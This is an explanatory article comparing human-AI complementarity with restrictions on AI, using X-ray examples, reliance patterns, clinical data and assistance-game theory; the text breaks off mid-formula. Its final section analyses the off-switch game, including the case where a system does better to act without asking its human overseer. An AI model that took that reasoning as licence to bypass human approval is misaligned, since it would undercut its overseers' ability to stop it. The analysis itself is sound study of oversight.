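# Human-AI complementarity and joint decision-making as an alternative to restricting AI

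## What complementarity and restriction mean

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a person and an AI system perform a task better together than either does alone. Researchers test for it by comparing the scores of the person, the system, and the two together on the same task. The idea has also entered the debate on AI policy, where some people argue that developers should make AI safe and useful mainly by designing it to work with people towards shared goals, and that limits on what AI may do should come second. Whether they are right depends on evidence and on what is meant by "cooperation" and "restriction", since each term covers several different things.

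### A hundred X-rays

In a hypothetical case, a doctor checks 100 X-rays for broken bones. Alone, she gets 80 right, and an AI system alone gets 85 right. When she sees the system's answer before deciding, she gets 83 right. This is augmentation, because the doctor does better with the system than without it, but not complementarity, because the pair does worse than the system alone. A hospital that compared only 80 with 83 would call the purchase a success, but if it cared only about the number of correct readings, it would do better to use the system without the doctor.

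Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, call complementarity "synergy". They consider augmentation, or beating the human alone, a sensible measure where law, ethics or safety rule out full automation. But they add that most people who discuss the potential of human-AI systems have the stricter standard of synergy in mind, since otherwise they would just use whichever of the human or the AI is better. Across the 106 experiments they pooled, the average human-AI pair beat the human alone but not the better of the human or the AI alone. A human can also achieve augmentation by copying a better AI. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts* (2020), an experimental study of whether AI explanations help human-AI teams, noted that earlier reports of gains from explanations all came from settings where the AI alone was more accurate than both the human alone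 and the best human-AI team.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition for complementarity as an inequality:

$$L_{HAI}(D) < \min\{L_H(D),\; L_{AI}(D)\}$$

Here *D* is a set of cases with known answers, and the three *L* terms are the errors of the pair, the human and the AI on those cases. In the X-ray case, these errors are 0.17, 0.20 and 0.15. The pair fails the test because its error is not below 0.15, the smaller of the two solo errors. A pair that only equals its better member also fails.

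Suppose that the doctor and the system are both right on 70 X-rays and both wrong on 5. On 10 only the doctor is right, and on 15 only the system is. The pair's score then depends on how the doctor settles those 25 disagreements. Of the 15 answers that only the system got right, she accepts 9 and rejects 6. Of the 10 that only she got right, she keeps her first reading on 4 and switches to the system's answer on 6. The pair is therefore right on 70 + 9 + 4 = 83 X-rays.

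Over-reliance means giving way to a wrong answer from the system, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. The doctor makes each error six times. Avoiding either error would raise the pair's score to 89, which would achieve complementarity, and avoiding both would raise it to 95. Ferrario and colleagues call the ideal "appropriate reliance", in which the person follows the system when she was wrong and it is right, and ignores it when she was right and it is wrong. The pair could even pass 95 if talking a case through led to an answer that neither had first given, which their definition allows.

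Automation bias is a person's tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or her own correct judgement. It can cause over-reliance, but so can time pressure. A doctor with no time to check the system's answers will accept some wrong ones whatever her attitude to machines. Training might weaken the bias, but it will not give her more time for each X-ray. A warning that makes her suspicious of every answer may only replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

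Complementarity is a narrow measure, and Ferrario and colleagues list what it leaves out. Computing it requires the right answers, so it describes past cases and cannot guide a doctor reading a new X-ray. Researchers also know little about how well it lasts when the developer updates the system or the person learns. It is relative, so a doctor who got 40 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and a system that got 45 would achieve it with a joint score of 50, the score expected from flipping a coin. A good total can hide worse results for one group of patients. The inequality also omits the size of the gain, the time, effort and monitoring it required, fairness, and compliance with the law. An analyst can change the loss function so that a missed fracture counts for more than a false alarm, but somebody must then choose the weights. A pair can therefore achieve complementarity and still be unsafe,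 so anyone who offers it as a substitute for limits on AI needs a further argument about the harms that an average does not measure.

### Four kinds of restriction

A restriction is a rule or decision that limits an AI's uses, capabilities, autonomy or pace of development. Governments impose restrictions, as do companies on their own products and hospitals on their own staff. It is useful to distinguish four kinds, all of which the X-ray system can illustrate.

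A regulator might forbid a use or a capability, such as reading children's X-rays. A hospital might instead limit the system's autonomy, letting it sort the queue of patients but not write in their records, or limit access to it, letting only trained radiologists log in. A hospital or a law might require human approval, such as a doctor's signature on each report before it goes out. Approval is a strict form of human oversight, which includes any arrangement that lets a person monitor, override or stop an AI system. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to make such oversight possible for high-risk systems. Finally, the developer might slow or pause development and hold back the next version, as the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic did with parts of their training in 2026.

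These restrictions affect joint work in very different ways. A ban prevents any human-AI pair from forming for the forbidden use. Limits on autonomy and access affect how the pair divides the work. An approval rule creates a pair where the hospital might otherwise have run the machine without a person involved. A pause leaves existing pairs unchanged but delays those that a better system would make possible.

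### Where the choice is real

Complementarity is a measured result, a shared goal is a property of a system's design, and restriction is a tool of governance, so one arrangement can have all three. A developer could share the doctor's goal and train an X-ray system to catch the fractures that doctors tend to miss, the hospital could require a doctor's signature on every report, and an audit a year later could find that the doctor and the system do better together than either does alone. Any of the three can also occur without the others. A system with an admirable goal may still make its user perform worse, and a pair may achieve complementarity with software whose designers never thought about the doctor. To that extent, "cooperation versus restriction" is a false choice, since an approval rule, for example, is both a restriction and a form of joint work.

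The choice is real in at least four situations.

- The machine alone is more accurate than the pair. In the constructed case, requiring the doctor's decision costs two correct readings in every hundred. A hospital may accept that price because it wants somebody to be accountable, but it cannot have both the 85 and the doctor's independent say. If she signs whatever the system proposes, the score rises to 85 and her approval has become a formality.
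- Speed is the point. A system that must wait for a signature before each action cannot act faster than a person can read.
- The limit is a ban or a pause. It then stops or postpones the benefits of joint work together with the harms, and better design of the partnership does not bring them back.
- The person's own goal is the danger. A fraudster and an AI system can share a goal perfectly and achieve complementarity at fraud. Good joint design makes that pair worse for everyone else. What helps is a limit on the use, on the capability or on who gets access.

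The fraudster is the hardest of these cases for anyone who wants to replace restriction with cooperation, because the partnership itself works. The first two situations are problems for supporters of restriction, because requiring a person in the loop can make results worse or slower without making anyone safer.

### Fitts and Licklider

The idea of dividing work by comparative strengths is older than most of computing. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951) listed what people and machines each did better. It was a research plan that ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University delivered in March 1951 to the American board developing air-navigation equipment. The psychologists thought people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising,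 storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once. They qualified the lists by saying they could not foresee what engineers might build.

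In a less famous argument from the same chapter, which bears more directly on restriction, Fitts and colleagues doubted that people could supervise automatic equipment. A human monitor grows bored and inattentive during long stretches of inactivity and sometimes falls asleep, and a controller cannot take over in an emergency unless he already understands the current traffic and what happened shortly before. They therefore proposed that machines monitor people instead, with equipment that would make it impossible for anyone to break a basic safety rule, for example by assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. This would place a hard limit on the human within a cooperative system. They offered the proposal as a hypothesis in need of testing, and the foreword to their report included a warning that others might dispute it.

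The lists have drawn criticism ever since, and by 1962 Fitts himself was calling his list "trivial and somewhat misleading". de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, collect the objections and defend the lists as a rough but useful theory of what people automate. One group of critics holds that comparing people with machines item by item treats them as substitutes, whereas automating one part of a job changes the rest of it and creates new human strengths and weaknesses. (These critics also use the word "complementarity", but they mean mutual dependence, not a measured gain.) de Winter and Dodou reply that such theories give an engineer no explicit answer on whether to automate a given function.

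Some of the advantages in the human column have also weakened. De Winter and Dodou conceded in 2011 that machine learning had enabled computers to reason inductively and that software could, under certain circumstances, recognise faces better than people. A division of labour based on a fixed list of human advantages becomes outdated when those advantages disappear, which is a reason to measure complementarity again whenever the system changes.

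J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist and computer scientist, gave the partnership between people and computers its best-known name, "symbiosis", in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He borrowed the term from biology, where the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it cannot reproduce without each other. In his scheme, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. He admitted that his evidence was slight. He had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time preparing to think, by finding information, converting it into comparable form and plotting graphs. His definition of symbiosis excluded systems in which people merely do whatever engineers failed to automate.

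Licklider also saw that such a partnership would need a different kind of instruction. Programmers of his day told a computer each step to take, while people usually tell each other what to achieve and how to know when it is done. He wanted computers that could work from goals. He did not discuss what happens when the computer has the goal slightly wrong, and much of the later theory of AI safety starts from that problem.

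Licklider also did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He wrote that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm", and he was willing to concede the distant future of thinking to machines alone. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would need until 1980 to do much militarily significant problem solving by themselves. He reckoned that this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He even qualified the human role of setting goals with "at least in the early years". He saw joint work as a long and valuable interim, so anyone who proposes it today as a lasting alternative to restriction is claiming more than he did.

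### What each kind of evidence can answer

No single kind of study can settle whether joint design could replace limits on AI. Formal theory can show what must be true of a person and an AI system for the pair to outperform the better of the two, and under what assumptions a machine that has to learn a person's goals will let the person correct it, but not how often those assumptions hold. Laboratory experiments can measure that for the tasks they use, because the experimenter knows the right answers and can score the human, the AI and the pair on the same cases. Most older experiments tested systems that predict a label or a number, so experiments with language models and with AI agents, which take sequences of actions with tools, are needed to determine whether the findings carry over.

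Clinical trials test whether patient outcomes or diagnoses are better when doctors share the work with an AI than under ordinary care. A trial without an AI-only arm can show augmentation but not complementarity. Records of everyday use in medicine, driving, chess and software can show whether a gain lasts under routine use and real workloads, and whether people lose their unaided ability (deskilling), but these records often lack a fair comparison group. Legal texts, read together with studies of how people apply them, can show whether people really make the decisions the law requires of them. Incident reports describe how joint arrangements and limits on AI fail, sometimes in great detail, but they don't give a failure rate because they leave out the cases where nothing went wrong.

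## Formal conditions for a team to beat its better member

### Eight patterns of reliance

A pair that keeps every answer its members agree on can gain or lose only on the cases where they disagree. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this into a test by recording, for each decision, whether the person's own answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were each right. They code right as 1 and wrong as 0, and call the eight possible combinations reliance patterns. The table sorts the 100 X-rays from the earlier example into these patterns. The doctor alone got 80 right, the system alone got 85, and the doctor with the system's answers got 83.

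| Pattern (doctor, system, final) | What happened | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both were right and the answer stood | 70 |
| 110 | Both were right but the final answer was wrong | 0 |
| 101 | The doctor kept her right answer against a wrong system | 4 |
| 100 | The doctor gave up her right answer for a wrong one | 6 |
| 011 | The doctor was wrong and accepted the right answer | 9 |
| 010 | The doctor was wrong and rejected the right answer | 6 |
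| 001 | Both were wrong but the final answer was right | 0 |
| 000 | Both were wrong and so was the final answer | 5 |

The pair's score is the sum of the patterns that end in 1, and the system's score is the sum of those with a 1 in the middle. Subtracting the system's score from the pair's leaves

$$n_{pair} - n_{AI} = (n_{101} + n_{001}) - (n_{010} + n_{110})$$

and the same step for the doctor gives

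$$n_{pair} - n_{H} = (n_{011} + n_{001}) - (n_{100} + n_{110})$$

If the pair always keeps an answer its members share, patterns 001 and 110 are empty. The pair then beats the system only if 101 outnumbers 010, that is, if the doctor corrects the system's errors more often than she overturns its correct answers. It beats the doctor only if 011 outnumbers 100, that is, if the system's advice corrects more of her errors than it causes. In the example, the doctor corrects 4 errors and overturns 6 correct answers, so the pair gets two fewer cases right than the system. The advice corrects 9 of her errors and causes 6, so the pair gets three more right than she does alone.

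Campagner and colleagues call these two conditions Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction, and they prove that a pair that keeps any answer its members share achieves complementarity exactly when both hold. If the AI is the more accurate member overall, Human Correction is enough, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the human. These results hold for any set of scored decisions, so no experiment could refute them, and they don't explain how to get people to correct the right errors. But an analyst can use them to find where a pair is losing accuracy, which an overall score can't show.

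They also show that sensible-looking behaviour may not be enough for complementarity. Campagner and colleagues define appropriate reliance as accepting right advice more often than rejecting it, and rejecting wrong advice more often than accepting it. This is looser than the ideal described earlier, which allowed no errors. Suppose that the doctor accepts 8 of the 15 answers that only the system got right, and keeps 6 of the 10 that only she got right. She passes both tests, but the pair scores 84, which is still below the system's score. A hospital could therefore train its staff to meet this standard and still not get complementarity.

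### How a better AI raises the bar

In the X-ray example, settling all 25 disagreements correctly would bring the pair to 95, the highest score possible for a pair that only chooses between its members' answers. The pair must settle more than 10 correctly to beat the doctor and more than 15 to beat the system. Always following the system would settle 15 correctly. Tossing a coin would settle 12.5 correctly on average, enough to beat the doctor, which is one reason augmentation is so much easier to achieve than complementarity.

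Suppose only the human is right on *a* cases and only the AI is right on *b*. To beat its better member, the pair must get more of these *a* + *b* cases right than the larger of *a* and *b*. The most it can gain over that member is the smaller of the two.

Suppose the developer improves the system until it gets 97 right, while the doctor stays at 80. Both are right on 78 X-rays, only the doctor on 2, only the system on 19, and neither on 1. The ceiling rises to 99, but to beat the system the pair must now settle more than 19 of 21 disagreements correctly, so it can make at most one mistake. In the first example the doctor settled 13 of 25 correctly. At that rate the new pair would score about 89. Giving her the final decision would now lose eight correct readings in a hundred compared with using the system alone, up from two in the first example, although her skill and her attitude to the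 machine have not changed.

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, state a similar condition as a ratio. The stronger the AI is relative to the human, the more selective the human must be in ignoring its advice. With the older system, the doctor has to reject wrong advice more than 1.5 times as often as right advice (15 divided by 10). She rejects both kinds 40 per cent of the time, so she is no more likely to override the AI when it is wrong than when it is right. With the better system, the ratio must exceed 9.5.

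### The dominance trap in seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues describe a related "dominance trap", in which a strong AI can prevent complementarity by making people try less hard to correct it. This adds a psychological mechanism to the arithmetic. They illustrate it with data from seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The spinal X-ray and colorectal studies used real AI systems, and the other five used simulated ones.

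| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | AI errors rescued (101) | Correct AI answers spoiled (010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
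| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

The pairs achieved complementarity in three studies, and in all three the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. In the four studies where the AI was better, the clinicians replaced correct AI answers with wrong ones more often than they corrected the AI's errors. In the study of inflammatory lesions, the pairs fell short of the AI by only 21 readings out of 4,480.

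This pattern fits the arithmetic well, but the counts are evidence against the psychological claim. If working with strong systems had made clinicians less willing to correct them, clinicians in the four failures should have given up many right answers. They kept about 85 to 91 per cent of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, compared with only 64 per cent in the successful colorectal study. The teams failed because clinicians also held on to their wrong answers. They accepted the AI's correct advice in only 16 to 41 per cent of the cases where they needed it, compared with about 80 per cent in the colorectal and spinal studies. The failures therefore look more like under-reliance than deference, and asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may have made the under-reliance worse.

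Seven studies are too few to settle the matter, and Campagner and colleagues do not present them as a controlled test. The largest gain, nine points on spinal X-rays, comes from the smallest study, with seven orthopaedic specialists and twelve images. Its counts add up to 288 readings, though one reading of each image by each specialist would give 84. The specialists also broke the rule about shared answers, turning 16 shared right answers into wrong ones and 10 shared wrong answers into right ones, but they resolved disagreements so well that the pair still did far better than its better member.

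### Why stated confidence is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule for combining the doctor's and the system's stated confidence, such as averaging the two figures or following the more confident member, is guaranteed to match even the less accurate of the two. They consider two or more "agents", human or machine, each of which gives a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. They assume that every agent is calibrated, so that fractures are present in 40 per cent of the X-rays to which the doctor gives a 40 per cent chance. A strategy is any fixed rule that turns the agents' probabilities into a yes or a no. They call a strategy reliable if it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate agent in every possible setting.

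The theorem states that every reliable strategy, meaning one that never does worse than the worst agent, essentially always follows the same agent. Averaging, majority voting and following the most confident agent all fail to meet this minimal standard in some settings.

A small example, built like the settings in their proof, shows how this can happen even when both members report their confidence honestly and accurately.

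| X-rays | Truth | Doctor's probability of a fracture | System's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No fracture | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | Fracture | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 12 | Fracture | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The doctor and the system are both calibrated. Two of the five X-rays that the doctor rates at a 40 per cent chance of fracture show one, as do 12 of the 15 that the system rates at 80 per cent. The doctor alone gets 15 of the 17 right and the system alone gets 14. The average of their estimates is always above one half, so the pair reports a fracture on every X-ray and gets 14 right. If we add 17 more X-rays on which the doctor and the system swap roles, each member alone gets 29 of the 34 right and the pair gets 28. The pair also gets 28 right if it follows the more confident member on each X-ray.

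The team does not know how often fractures occur for each combination of the two members' predictions. Anyone who had kept a record would notice that there is never a fracture when one member gives 40 per cent and the other 80, and could then get all 34 right. The system's 80 per cent may be calibrated across all the cases to which it gives that figure, yet badly wrong for those on which the doctor disagrees.

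Peng and colleagues identify three ways around their theorem. First, if the agents' errors are independent, combining their votes can help, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on why a majority of jurors can be more accurate than any one of them. But nobody can guarantee that a person's errors and a machine's are independent. Second, developers can instead learn from joint data, meaning past cases that record both predictions and the right answer. Third, Peng and colleagues' theorem makes an exception for an agent that is completely certain, not just 95 per cent sure, because a calibrated agent that gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is always right. One member could therefore make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes.

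The theorem concerns guarantees across all possible settings, so it does not show that averaging fails in any particular hospital. It also covers only yes-or-no questions, fixed rules and performance measured by the number of right answers. Under squared error, averaging always does no worse than the less accurate member, and Peng and colleagues leave open the case of questions with more than two possible answers. Still, AI advice is usually deployed by showing a person a probability and letting her decide how to use it, which provides neither independence nor joint data. A hospital that wants some assurance of complementarity has to test the doctor and the system on the same cases.

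### Different information and different abilities

Joint data can help only if the two members fail on different cases. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) trace such differences to information and capability. The members may have different information, for example when a radiologist has talked to the patient but the system has only the image. They may also have different capabilities, so that they process the same information differently.

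They also distinguish the gain available to a pair from the gain it realises. In their illustration, an AI gets 13 of 25 decisions wrong and a human gets 15 wrong, with 5 errors in common. The available gain over the AI alone is therefore 13 errors. The pair could remove 8 of them by taking the human's answer where only the human is right, but the other 5 require an answer that neither member gave alone. The pair ends with 9 errors, a realised gain of 4. It corrects 3 of the 8 errors that only the AI made and 3 of the 5 shared errors, but it also gets 2 decisions wrong that the AI got right on its own.

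A team can more easily find an answer that neither member gave when the task is to estimate a number. If a house is worth $700,000 and the two estimates are $600,000 and $780,000, their average is $690,000, which is closer than either estimate. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that a rule that only picks one of the two answers can never beat the better answer on each case, and presents this as an impossibility result for complementarity. His benchmark is the ceiling, which is 95 in the first X-ray example. A pair that scores 90 fails his test but still beats the better member's 85, which is complementarity in the ordinary sense, so the result does not rule out a useful partnership.

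Hemmer and colleagues tested each source in an online experiment. To study information, they asked 101 participants to estimate the prices of 15 houses, first alone and then after seeing an AI's estimate. The AI used the address, size and number of rooms, and its average error was $163,080. Participants who saw only the same data had an average error of $251,282 alone and $160,095 with the AI, which was not significantly better than the AI alone. Participants who also saw a photograph of the house had an average error of $200,510 alone and $148,009 with the AI, which was significantly better than the AI alone. The photograph made participants more useful to the pair, even though their own estimates were still much less accurate than the AI's.

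In the capability experiment, 144 participants classified 15 distorted images with help from one of two AI systems. Hemmer and colleagues had trained one in the ordinary way and the other, the complementary AI, to do well on images that people find hard. Working alone, each AI got about 27 per cent of the images wrong, and the participants got about 30 per cent wrong. Participants helped by the ordinary AI got 24.7 per cent wrong and those helped by the complementary AI got 14.6 per cent wrong, so systems with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much they help people.

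The size of that gain calls for some caution, because Hemmer and colleagues picked the 15 images so that the two systems would perform equally well but make different errors. On the full test set, the complementary AI had an error of 33.75 per cent, against 26.66 per cent for the other system. A developer who trains an AI to complement a doctor may therefore have to accept a system that performs worse alone, which matters if the hospital later removes the doctor from the process or if she stops checking the AI's output.

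Another way to see the value of different errors is to let a computer combine the answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, collected human and machine classifications of 4,800 images with varying amounts of visual noise. Each person gave one label and a confidence of low, medium or high, while each machine gave a probability for every label. Their model treats both as noisy signs of hidden scores for each possible label, estimates from images with known answers how strongly the two sets of scores move together, and then works out the most probable label for new images. For two equally able members, the strength of the combined signal is

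$$r = \frac{a}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

where *a* measures how far the right label stands out, *σ* is the noise, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two members' scores. A higher *r* means a more accurate pair. At a correlation of 1 the second member adds nothing.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a machine, against about 0.7 between two people or between two machines. By the formula, a pair correlated at 0.7 has a signal about 8 per cent stronger than one member's alone, and a pair correlated at 0.4 has one about 20 per cent stronger. A very weak partner can cancel this advantage. Adding AlexNet, the weakest of their image classifiers, to a person did not always beat adding a second person. They also use a different standard for complementarity from the one used so far, which is that a mixed pair must beat both a pair of humans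 and a pair of machines. Their model combined the answers, so the results show what could be gained by combining them, not how well people would have done so.

The model also needs images with known answers, and users of a new system often have none. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who knows her own accuracy and how often the AI agrees with her, but not how closely its predictions track the truth. They ask when she can be sure of doing better with the AI than alone, which is augmentation. If the AI's predictions track the truth at least to some minimum degree, and its errors are unrelated to hers or tend to go the opposite way, using its advice cautiously is guaranteed to help. If their errors tend to go the same way, the guarantee holds only if the AI is good enough, or her own judgement poor enough, to outweigh the shared errors.

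Byun and Wilder compared human predictions with those of large language models on forecasting and social-science questions, and found that the two tended to err in the same direction. Telling the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced this overlap but did not reliably remove it. The low error correlation that Steyvers and colleagues measured in image classifiers may therefore be a poor guide to newer systems that learn from human writing.

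### Deciding who takes which case

A pair can avoid settling disagreements altogether if it divides the cases beforehand. Under deferral, the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to a human. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed learning such a rule from data in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag, among others, developed the approach further. The basic logic is a comparison of costs. The AI should pass on a case *x* when

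$$e_H(x) + c < e_{AI}(x)$$

where the *e* terms are the expected costs of a human error and an AI error on cases like *x*, and *c* is the cost of the human's time.

Suppose the first X-ray system, which gets 85 of 100 images right, can flag 20 images on which it gets 12 right and the doctor gets 16. It gets 73 of the other 80 right. If the doctor reads only the flagged images, the team gets 89 right, which beats both members, and she reads 20 X-rays instead of 100. Each referral adds an average of 0.2 correct readings, so referral is worthwhile as long as her time on one X-ray costs less than a fifth of what an error costs.

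Those 20 images are hard to find. The rule has to estimate where the doctor is strong as well as where the system is weak, which again requires joint data, and a rule fitted to one doctor may work badly for another. Campagner and colleagues also cite work by De Toni and colleagues (2024) showing that finding the best solution is computationally infeasible in general. Such results concern the hardest versions of a problem, so a developer may still find a rule that is good enough, but without assurance that it is the best. Deferral also gives up the second opinion, so nobody catches the system's 7 errors on the 80 X-rays it keeps. A law that required a doctor's decision on every report would forbid this arrangement.

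Fügener and colleagues simulated a more flexible division, using answers from 306 online workers who sorted 100 images into ten classes. The AI alone classified 77 correctly. Compared with one person working alone on each image, using the AI for everything raised accuracy by 8.89 percentage points, and giving every person the AI's advice raised it by 11.71. Allocating each image according to the AI's certainty raised it by 19.51. When there were enough workers for one per image, the AI classified the 64 easiest images alone, a person with AI advice classified each of another 16, and small groups of people classified the 20 hardest.

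Most of the improvement came from assigning the right worker to each image. Giving people advice reduced the improvement slightly, by 0.39 points. The advantage also depended on having people who were good enough. In simulations where the AI was better than the workers, full automation gained 25.94 points and allocation gained 25.55. Where the AI was worse than the workers, automation lost 8.20 points and allocation gained 6.82. Fügener and colleagues estimated people's performance from the same 100 images they used to test the plan, so the gains on new images could be smaller.

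### A second person to break ties

Deferral needs data about the human, and advice needs a human who can tell good advice from bad. The hybrid confirmation tree needs neither. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person, also working without the AI's advice, breaks the tie. (AI triage in mammography likewise saves human readings for selected cases.)

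Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, containing 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. The datasets covered skin cancer, colonoscopy, online reviews, deepfakes, news headlines and predictions of rearrest. The tree was more accurate than advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 points. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51 per cent of the time and so made poor tie-breakers.

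These comparisons are all between the tree and people who received AI advice. Where advice left people below the AI alone, the tree narrowed the gap but did not always close it. Berger and colleagues built the tree afterwards by pairing answers that people had given separately, so these data don't show how tie-breakers behave when they know that a colleague and a machine disagree. The tree also uses more human labour, since it needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. A fairer comparison might be with two people who both receive advice.

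When people saw correct advice that contradicted them, they adopted it only 34 per cent of the time, whereas the tie-breaker sided with a correct AI 71 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong, people receiving advice kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time, but the tie-breaker rejected the AI's error only 47 per cent of the time, because people often get the same cases wrong as the AI does. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. On the cases where the AI was wrong, the tree was almost 12 percentage points less accurate than advice. A hospital that wants a human check mainly to catch rare and dangerous AI errors could therefore find the tree a worse safeguard than advice, despite its higher overall accuracy.

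Applied to the 25 disagreements in the first X-ray example, these rates give about 83 correct readings with advice and 85.4 with the tree, which only just beats the system's 85. If all errors were independent, the accuracy of the tree would be

$$\pi = p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})\,p_H + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H$$

where *p* is the accuracy of each human and of the AI. For doctors who are right 80 per cent of the time and a system that is right 85 per cent of the time, this comes to 91 per cent, so shared errors use up nearly all of the possible gain. The formula also puts a limit on what such doctors can add. Even with fully independent errors, the tree beats the system only while the system is less than about 94 per cent accurate. With the system that gets 97 right, the tree would get 95.

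## Theory of machines that pursue a person's goals

The conditions for a pair to beat its better member assume a fixed right answer. For example, a doctor and an AI system reading an X-ray are both trying to find out whether it shows a fracture. In much of the work people want from machines, the right result depends instead on what a particular person wants, which she may not have stated fully or correctly. Licklider hoped for computers that could work from goals. The theory of assistance games is about what such a computer should do while it is still unsure of the goal.

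### The assistance game

An assistance game is a formal model in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's goals but must learn what they are. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the model its best-known form. There are two players, a human and a robot. At each step both see the state of the world, both act, and both receive the same reward:

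$$r_t = R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$$

Here *s* is the state, the two *a* terms are the players' actions, and *θ* stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows *θ*. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of *θ* and updates these probabilities by watching what she does. Its payoff is her reward, so it does not adopt her desires as its own. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, but it should not want coffee itself.

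Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. The human values a paperclip at *θ* and a staple at 1 − *θ*. She moves first and can make two items in any mix. The robot watches and can then make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If *θ* is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own output, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would follow with 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 1.00 and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own work and gains 4.1 on the robot's. When both play as well as possible, she makes one of each whenever *θ* is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

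She is teaching the robot, since she chooses a slightly worse action so that it can learn from her choice. The robot likewise has a reason to ask about *θ*. If every value of *θ* is equally likely and the robot has learned nothing, its best choice is 50 of each, worth 50. A true answer would raise its average to about 68, so asking would be worthwhile if it reduced the reward by less than about 18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that nobody has to program teaching or learning as separate aims, because both follow from the shared reward.

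They also simulated a navigation task with 500 different reward settings. The robot estimated a simulated human's goals better when she chose her demonstrations to teach it than when she simply performed the task well. It learned best when it assumed she was fairly competent but not perfect. If it assumed she acted at random, it learned nothing from her, and if it assumed she was perfect, too many different goals fitted the same behaviour.

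The best strategies are hard to compute, and the calculation assumes that someone could program both players to follow an agreed plan, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient methods with a guarantee for players who interact repeatedly. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least about 63 per cent of what the best joint plan would have earned. But the guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too, and a real user may not.

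### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to a robot that a person may want to stop. The robot can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her what it proposes to do and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off.

Suppose a hospital's scheduling system could move a patient's scan to an earlier date. The change is worth +10 to her if she wants it and −20 if she doesn't, and the system estimates a 0.6 probability that she wants it. Moving the scan without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the system asks her first and she never makes a mistake, she allows the change only when it is good for her, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

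Asking is worth less if she gives the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, perhaps because she misreads the message. She then allows a good change with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, so asking is worth 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2 and is still the best option. The table also includes the case in which the system is 95 per cent sure she wants the change.

| Option | Probability 0.6 | Probability 0.95 |
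|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a human who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Ask a human who errs in 20% of cases | 3.2 | 7.4 |

At 0.95, the system does better to act than to ask the human who errs. If *p* is the probability that she wants the change and *e* is her error rate, the advantage of asking over acting is

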